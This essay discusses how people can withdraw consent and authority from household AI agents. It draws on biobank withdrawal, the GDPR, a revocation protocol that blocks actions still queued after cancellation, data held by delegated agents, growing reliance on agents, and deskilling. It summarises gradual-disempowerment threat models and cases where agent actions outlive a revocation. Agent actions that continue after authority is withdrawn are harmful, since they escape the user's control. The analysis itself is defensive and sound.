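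Melham and colleagues wrote in 2014 that participants cannot withdraw their data from projects under way. That claim is now too strong for research on a central platform. On 23 April 2026, UK Biobank suspended its platform because of the sale listings and terminated every running analysis. Researchers complained of threatened thesis deadlines and missed conference submissions, so nobody would want to do this each time one person leaves. HUNT also has a fair reason for letting current projects continue, since its partners need to know that they can finish. But biobanks should present this as a policy they have chosen, and say that withdrawing data from current projects is impossible only when they cannot reach the data.

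The EnCoRe project proposed attaching a person's choices to their encrypted data, which could help with copies. In such a system, a laboratory must meet Maria's conditions before a trusted service gives it the key. If Maria later refuses commercial research, the biobank updates her conditions and the service denies the key to the next company that requests it.

The protection lasts only while each use of the data needs a new key. A researcher who has saved a decrypted copy no longer needs a key, so Maria must rely on his contract and honesty. Prinsen (2024) similarly warns in *Introducing dynamic consent for improved trust and privacy* that ordinary security may keep intruders out but do too little about abuse by a legitimate recipient.

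### The rule in European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to withdraw, at any time, their consent to the use of their personal data. Withdrawing must be as easy as giving consent, so if Maria agreed to data sharing with one tap, a biobank could not require a posted letter to stop it. Withdrawal does not make earlier use of the data unlawful, and organisations must explain this before they ask for consent.

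After withdrawing consent, Maria has a separate right to ask an organisation to erase her data if it has no other legal ground for using it. Researchers may refuse if erasure would make their work impossible or seriously impair it. An organisation that erases data must normally tell everyone it shared the data with, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

The rule on withdrawing consent applies only where consent is the legal ground for using the data. Many research bodies ask participants for consent for ethical reasons, but their legal ground is the public interest, so participants may have to use other rights, such as the right to object. The rule also does not govern an agent's authority to send an email or buy a ticket, but it is still a good standard for agents. If Maria can connect her email account in one step, she should be able to disconnect it in one step.

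### What keeps running after an agent stops

Work that an agent has left with other companies can continue after the agent's own program has closed. Zhu and Wang (2026) explain in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* why three common signs that an agent has stopped are not enough.

A confirmed cancellation means only that a service has accepted the request to stop, or tried to act on it. Two widely used standards for agents treat cancellation as a request because remote work may already have gone too far to stop. Jobs that the task started elsewhere can also keep running.

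Ending the agent's process closes only that program. A scheduled job or a message waiting at another company can still proceed without it.

Revoking a token stops services from accepting that digital key. But the agent may already have used it to obtain another key, or to prepare a transaction that will go through without anyone checking the first key again.

Zhu and Wang give an example in which all three signs appear but the work still goes ahead. In Maria's case, her agent might ask a hotel to hold a room for a weekend trip. It then puts a message to confirm the booking in a queue, a list of jobs waiting for another program. Maria changes her mind and withdraws the agent's authority. The booking service acknowledges the cancellation, the token stops working and the agent's process ends. A minute later, the other program reaches the message in the queue and turns the hold into a paid booking.

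Stored approvals can outlast the task they were given for. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) therefore proposes checking them again at the moment of action.

Zhu and Wang reproduced the failure in a small simulation. A worker program had an action ready, received an order to cancel, confirmed the cancellation and then attempted the action anyway. With cancellation alone, the action went through in both runs. It also went through when the system ended the worker's authority without changing the service that received the action. When that service was also set to refuse the old authority, it rejected the action in both runs.

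These runs were among 17 test cases on local software, none involving a real hotel, bank or email provider. They support the claim that the receiving service has to enforce a withdrawal, but they do not show how often commercial agents fail this way.

### Closing every path opened under one grant

Zhu and Wang's solution tracks the grant and everything done under it. The system first permanently records that Maria's grant has ended, and from then on nobody can use the grant to issue or widen a permission. Each service that could carry out an action for the agent then puts up a barrier against the old grant. The barriers go up at different times, so a hotel might accept a booking after Maria withdraws but before its barrier is in place.

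For each service, let b be the point in its records when the barrier goes up, and k the point when it accepts an action under Maria's grant. Every accepted action must satisfy

k < b

The service must also provide a receipt for each action that was unfinished when Maria withdrew, and for each action it accepted between her withdrawal and its barrier. It refuses any action attempted after the barrier.

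The system also has to account for messages on their way between services. Suppose the travel company reports that it has nothing waiting to go out, and then sends a message. The hotel reports that it has received nothing, and then the message arrives. Both reports were true, but together they missed a live booking. The system therefore compares three lists, item by item:

messages sent = messages listed at withdrawal = messages with a known outcome

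The check has three possible results. "Stopped" means that every listed service has put up its barrier and the system has accounted for every action and message. "Not stopped" means that the check found something still open, such as a queued job. "Cannot tell" means that the check found nothing open, but some evidence is missing or contradictory.

A long silence is not enough to change the answer from "cannot tell" to "stopped", because a job that has ended and one that will resume tomorrow can look the same from outside. If a service never reveals what it is doing and offers no way to block the old grant, the answer may stay "cannot tell" permanently.

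"Stopped" means only that Maria's old grant can cause no new action at the listed services. Bookings accepted before the barriers were in place still stand, the agent keeps whatever it has read, and physical changes are not undone. Zhu and Wang treat repair as separate work that needs its own authority.

They prove that the check will not wrongly report "stopped" if certain conditions hold. Among other things, the list must include every service the agent could reach under the grant, and each service must enforce its barrier. That may be practical inside a company that controls its own systems. A household agent would need the hotel, the school's email provider and every shop to support the scheme. Until they do, Maria would probably often get the answer "cannot tell". She would still be better off with that answer than with a green tick that meant only that one program had closed.

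### When one agent has hired another

Withdrawal becomes harder when Maria's agent passes part of a task to another agent. Jenkins and colleagues warn that the second agent may never be told that Maria has withdrawn consent and may continue as if she hadn't. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* adds that an agent may keep a copy of information after losing access to the source.

Suppose Maria's agent asks a software travel agent to find a hotel. Maria then withdraws her grant of authority, but the message never reaches the travel agent. If the hotel itself blocks bookings made under withdrawn grants, it will still refuse the travel agent's booking. The main advantage of enforcing a withdrawal where the action happens is that it does not depend on every agent in the chain cooperating.

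A barrier is much less effective for information, because the travel agent needs nobody's permission to keep an address it already has. Jenkins and colleagues also point out that an agent's memories are hard to separate from what it needs in order to work. Maria's agent might delete her sister's emails about a diagnosis but keep a note saying "avoid family visits in April". Someone who knew the family might guess the reason, even though the note contains no medical details. Deletion should therefore cover summaries and notes as well as the original messages, and the company should identify any part of the memory it cannot separate out.

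### A payment already sent

If the agent sends €180 to the hotel a few seconds before Maria withdraws, and the connection fails before the hotel replies, the agent cannot determine whether the payment arrived. If it treats the payment as cancelled by the withdrawal, Maria may be charged for a room she thinks she has given up. If it resends the payment to find out, she may pay twice.

Zhu and Wang discuss a related system, AID-Guard. Its designers hold that revoking authority does not cancel a request already submitted. The parties have to find out what happened to it. In Maria's case, the agent company should use the payment's reference number to ask the hotel or the bank about it, and should not send the payment again. If the hotel never accepted the payment, a barrier can block any later attempt. If the hotel accepted it before the barrier went up, the withdrawal came too late. If nobody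 answers, Maria should see the payment listed as unresolved.

If the booking went through, getting the money back depends on the hotel's terms and the method of payment. It also requires a new request, and if Maria has ended the whole mandate, her agent no longer has authority to make one. She can write to the hotel herself, or authorise the agent to request this one refund and do nothing else. The company should offer her that choice on the withdrawal page, because she may not realise that stopping the agent also stops it from undoing what it has already done.

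### An agent that also works for Luca

Maria's husband, Luca, may have given the same agent authority of his own. Stopping the agent completely would then cancel his permission as well as hers. But if the agent carries on, it might finish Maria's tasks by claiming to act for Luca.

Zhu and Wang's method records whose permission is sufficient for each task. If either spouse can authorise a plumber's visit, the record contains two sets, {Maria} and {Luca}. If selling the family car needs both spouses' permission, the record contains one set, {Maria, Luca}. Maria's withdrawal stops the car sale because Luca's permission is not enough on its own. It also stops a booking on her personal card if Luca isn't authorised to use it.

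The plumber's visit can continue, but only after a recorded switch to Luca's permission. The system has to check that this permission is still valid and covers the remaining work, and the switch cannot widen the task. In the simulation, one task moved from one person's authority to another's. In a separate case that needed two permissions, the system did not proceed with only one.

This settles who has authority, but the couple could still be surprised. Maria might see the agent phoning the plumber and think her withdrawal had failed. Luca might not know that a task he never started was now running under his authority. The method requires checking his authority again but doesn't require anyone to ask him. For household tasks, the software should ask Luca before continuing them under his authority and tell Maria which ones will continue.

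The switch also does not change the agent's memory. An agent that learned about the diagnosis from Maria's mailbox could use that knowledge while working for Luca, even though he never had access to her email. Keeping a separate memory for each person would largely prevent this, but it would make the agent less useful when Maria and Luca plan things together.

### What a "withdraw" button can honestly promise

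An agent company can promise to stop whatever it controls. As soon as Maria presses the button, the company can refuse to start new tasks or issue new permissions. It can also promise to notify every service the agent has been using, but it cannot guarantee that they will all act on the notice.

The confirmation should therefore describe the result for each service. Suppose Maria withdraws at 14:02. Her email provider and two shops confirm that they will refuse the agent. The hotel reports that it accepted €180 at 14:01, and a car-hire firm has not replied. An accurate confirmation would show "stopped" for the email provider and the shops, list the hotel payment with a link for requesting a refund, and show "cannot tell" for the car-hire firm. It should not call the withdrawal complete until the firm answers.

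For deletion, the company can give a date by which it will erase its own copies and name the others it has asked to do the same. Maria should be able to save the record of unfinished tasks first, because otherwise she could lose the payment reference she needs for her refund or the only list of companies that have her address.

Biobanks could use a similar order. Melham and colleagues note that withdrawal is irreversible and suggest letting participants return to an earlier level of participation. A biobank could stop new research on Maria's samples the day she asks, then wait a short, stated period before destroying them, unless she wants them destroyed immediately. That would protect her at once and give her time to notice if she had pressed the wrong button.

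## Can people still withdraw once they rely on the agent?

Even if engineers solve every technical problem with revocation, so that Maria's button stops the agent everywhere at once, she will press it only if the agent causes more trouble than managing without it would. In March, managing without it means about an hour a week of shopping and email. After three years, it might mean finding out which bills are due, which shops hold her card and what the agent has promised the school. She might then put up with mistakes that would have led her to dismiss it in the first month. Her right to revoke is the same, but it protects her less because revoking would cause her more trouble, and she agreed to every step that added to that trouble.

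*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about whole societies. It says economies, cultures and governments serve people tolerably well because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human work and thought to function. A government that depends on taxpayers and soldiers, for instance, can't ignore them entirely. If AI does the work instead, that need weakens, and people who no longer earn wages also have less to spend. Human influence could shrink until nobody could restore it, even without any AI system seizing power.

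In this scenario, each AI system may do exactly what its user asked. Maria's agent could too. She tells it to keep the household supplied, answer routine messages and avoid calendar clashes, and it does all this well. To do so, it picks the shops, words the replies and decides which invitations to decline. A reviewer checking its log would find no overreach. But after three years Maria has stopped making these choices because the agent is reliable. She would have dismissed a careless one early on.

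People can depend on a good service without losing control, as when they use the same accountant for decades but remain free to hire another. Relying on an agent is more worrying if no practical alternative remains, or if the provider can raise its price or change its terms because customers can't easily leave. Kulveit and colleagues' larger claim is a forecast, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

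Some early evidence about individuals comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to disempower the user, though the rate was higher for topics such as relationships. In some conversations, Claude wrote entire personal messages that users apparently sent unchanged. Conversations with the potential to disempower users became more common over time, and users rated them more highly. The study covered chatbot conversations and measured potential rather than actual harm, but it suggests that a company can't rely on satisfied customers to tell it when they are giving up too much.

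### What leaving costs

A donor who leaves a biobank loses little that she uses. Someone who left CHRIS might miss the newsletters and the clinical results from follow-up visits, but her routine would stay the same. But when Maria dismisses her agent, she loses its help the same day. The company may also hold the only convenient list of her subscriptions and unfinished tasks. She may be out of practice at handling them herself, and she has probably filled the time the agent saved her with other things.

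People can be reluctant to stop using AI simply because work takes longer without it. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure how much AI speeds up experienced software developers by randomly forbidding it for some of their tasks. In surveys, 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One completed none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. Another compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

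These developers had typically worked on open-source software for ten years, so few of them could have forgotten how to program. METR thinks they mainly expected AI to save them more time than before. METR had also cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made slow tasks less attractive. Still, the example shows that people can come to have more to lose by withdrawing, even when they keep their skills.

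Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten frequent users of AI chatbots in South Korea to work without them for four days. Some postponed tasks until the study ended or gave them up, and others accepted lower standards in their writing. Asking a colleague for help felt like an imposition, although two participants found people more helpful than the software. Participants also understood their work better and felt it was their own. The researchers had chosen people who scored high on dependence, most of them in their twenties, so the study illustrates what withdrawal is like for heavy users but can't show how common these problems are.

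### Permissions widen with use

The best figures on how authority grows come from programming. Anthropic reports that people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which describes a February 2026 study by Anthropic, new users approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had completed about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work an agent does before handing control back.)

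By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had also created a permanent rule that let the agent run shell commands without asking, according to Anthropic. Shell commands are typed instructions that can start programs and change or delete files. The share of users with such a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic counts 5% of the rules as allowing any shell command and another 43% as allowing anything run through a language such as Python, which is nearly the same in practice.

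In its own report on the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic interprets the move to automatic approval as "a steady accumulation of trust". On this reading, beginners approve each step and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which gives this reading some support. Giving up permission prompts may also reduce safety only slightly, because people catch few dangerous commands that way. Anthropic adds that Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some users may simply have switched to the setting they preferred.

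The same figures could instead reflect drift, where people give up control for convenience without deciding how much they want to keep. A turn without approvals can contain many unreviewed actions, so interruptions per turn could rise even if users were no more attentive. People the agent had let down may also have quit long before their 750th session, leaving a more trusting group.

The interruptions are reasonable evidence that experienced users still supervise the agent, but the broad rules look more like drift. Someone who had learned to trust a few commands could have allowed only those. A rule that allows all Python commands also covers programs that nobody has written yet. Following the same users over time would be a better test, particularly if it showed whether they narrowed the agent's permissions after a serious mistake.

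These rules can also stay in a user's settings after the habits that produced them have ended. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules but doesn't delete them, so they apply again as soon as she switches to another mode. Someone who leaves auto mode because she wants to be asked more often could therefore bring back a forgotten rule that lets most commands run without asking her.

### What happens to skills

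In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had 667 American adults solve fraction problems and gave about half of them an AI assistant. After 11 problems, the researchers took the assistant away and set three more. People who had used it solved 71% of these, compared with 77% for those who had worked alone throughout. Among the assistant users, those who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%.

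Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the difference between those who used it for answers and those who used it for hints is only suggestive, though both groups had done about equally well on a test beforehand. The session took about 15 minutes and nobody earned more for solving more problems, so some of the drop may have come from annoyance at losing the assistant. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) raises the same doubt about such experiments generally. It also describes a longer study of nearly 1,000 high-school students. Those who had practised with unrestricted access to an AI tutor scored 17% lower than the comparison group in a later exam without it.

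These results apply more directly to Maria's daughter than to Maria, who already knows how to question a bill or phone a dentist. Her daughter may never learn to do these things if the agent always does them.

Evidence about losing an existing skill comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which software can highlight possible growths on a screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) discusses a Polish study of doctors before and after their clinics introduced such software. When working without the software, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before its introduction and 22.4% afterward. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) notes that only 19 doctors took part and that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection.

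Pedersen, Mori and colleagues found no such loss in a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026). They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after the doctors used the software. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they used it and 27.2% after they stopped. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the margin of error also allows a fall to about 23%, so the trial does not rule out a loss nearly as large as the one in Poland.

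In both studies the doctors kept doing the examinations themselves, whereas Maria's agent takes over whole tasks and leaves her no practice. But she could relearn how to order groceries in an afternoon. The research on pilots that Margondai and colleagues cite suggests a more likely problem. Automation left pilots' manual skills mostly intact but weakened their awareness of the situation and their ability to work out what had failed. Maria would still remember how to pay a bill, but might no longer know which bills she has or why one has doubled.

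Margondai and colleagues also cite evidence that useful tools don't always make people less able. Reviews of classroom studies found that calculators improved students' problem-solving, and an analysis covering more than 400,000 older adults linked technology use to a lower risk of cognitive impairment. Margondai and colleagues leave open whether AI that also does the reasoning and writing will be different.

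### What people want to keep

People may also want to keep doing tasks that an agent could do well. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz et al., 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each person considered nine of 45 tasks and said how much of each an AI system should do if it could do all of it. They wanted it to do the entire task in 15% of answers and none of it in 16%. They were most willing to hand over communication completely (25.3%) and most likely to refuse any help with mental health and emotional support (31.8%).

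In the survey, people who had already used AI for a task tended to want more of it automated, even after the researchers accounted for trust and expected savings. Using AI may have changed what they wanted, or people who liked delegating may have tried it earlier. The survey can't separate these explanations, and its tasks were hypothetical. But if preferences shift with use, Maria should decide early what she wants to keep doing herself. She could record in the mandate that she writes to her sister herself, along with her reason, and see that reason before changing the term.

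### Remedies and their limits

Several measures could keep withdrawal practical. If permissions expired by default, the broad rules that Claude Code users leave in their settings would lapse, though Maria would still renew the permissions she relies on most. A renewal page could list what she would have to do herself if she said no, so that she at least sees how much she has handed over.

Letting unused permissions lapse would reduce the damage a hijacked or mistaken agent could do, with little inconvenience to Maria. But it would barely affect her reliance on the agent, because she doesn't depend on the permissions it removes. The software would also have to measure use narrowly. Otherwise, a rule allowing all Python programs would count as active every day even if the agent only ever ran two of them.

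Practicing without the agent addresses reliance on it. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which discusses medical training, observes that each act of delegation may be reasonable even though together they wear away the skill. It says the simplest remedy in principle is to bring back the lost practice. Maria could switch the agent off for one week every three months and run the household herself. While she could still turn it back on, she would find out which passwords she lacks and which payments she can't explain.

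The Korean study shows how such a week might fail. If Maria knows the agent will return on Monday, she can leave everything difficult until then. The week should therefore include tasks with deadlines, such as paying a bill, and she should separately try rare tasks, such as renewing the insurance. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) points out that keeping a less capable worker involved in a workplace builds skill but lowers output in the meantime. For the same reason, Maria might reasonably practise only what she would need in the first few days without an agent.

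Smaller changes might preserve some practice during ordinary use. In an experiment described in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people handed over less of their thinking to an AI assistant when they received feedback that helped them regulate their use of it. Price may also matter. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people solving logic puzzles asked for more help when each request cost less, and under a flat monthly subscription, an extra request costs Maria nothing.

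Portable records would make it easier to leave a company. Maria should be able to download her standing rules, the log, her list of regular payments and any open tasks, in a form that she can read and another agent can use. European law already lets people obtain a machine-readable copy of some of the personal data they have given a company, but this right does not generally cover what the company has inferred about them. With full records she could change providers in a day, which would give her current one a reason to treat her well. She would still depend on an agent, and the new company would receive her family's history.

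### When refusing is not up to Maria

These remedies assume that Maria decides whether to use an agent, but at work her employer may decide. Administrators can set the default mode for an entire organisation. According to Anthropic, the American company Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. An employee may be able to change the mode for a session, but she can't easily refuse the tool if her manager sets deadlines assuming that everyone uses it.

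The pressure can also be informal. One of Oh and colleagues' participants, a graduate student, said that even his professor told him to use AI to get paperwork over with. Another had once considered it cheating to use AI but had come to believe that people who didn't use it only harmed themselves. Both could technically refuse, but refusing would have put them at a disadvantage.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to put companies in the same position. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't, and both may stop training people for work they expect AI to take over. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions or tax income generated by AI to support human work. But the more such rules cost companies, the more reason they have to evade them, and a country that acts alone may fall behind others. Kulveit and colleagues therefore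 see limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps.

Other people's choices can also remove Maria's alternatives at home. If most parents let agents deal with the school, the school might close its phone line and accept only messages in a format that agents use. Maria could then revoke her agent's authority completely and still need an agent to report that her daughter is ill. No setting in her account would help, because the phone line will stay open only if the school chooses to keep it or a rule requires it to.
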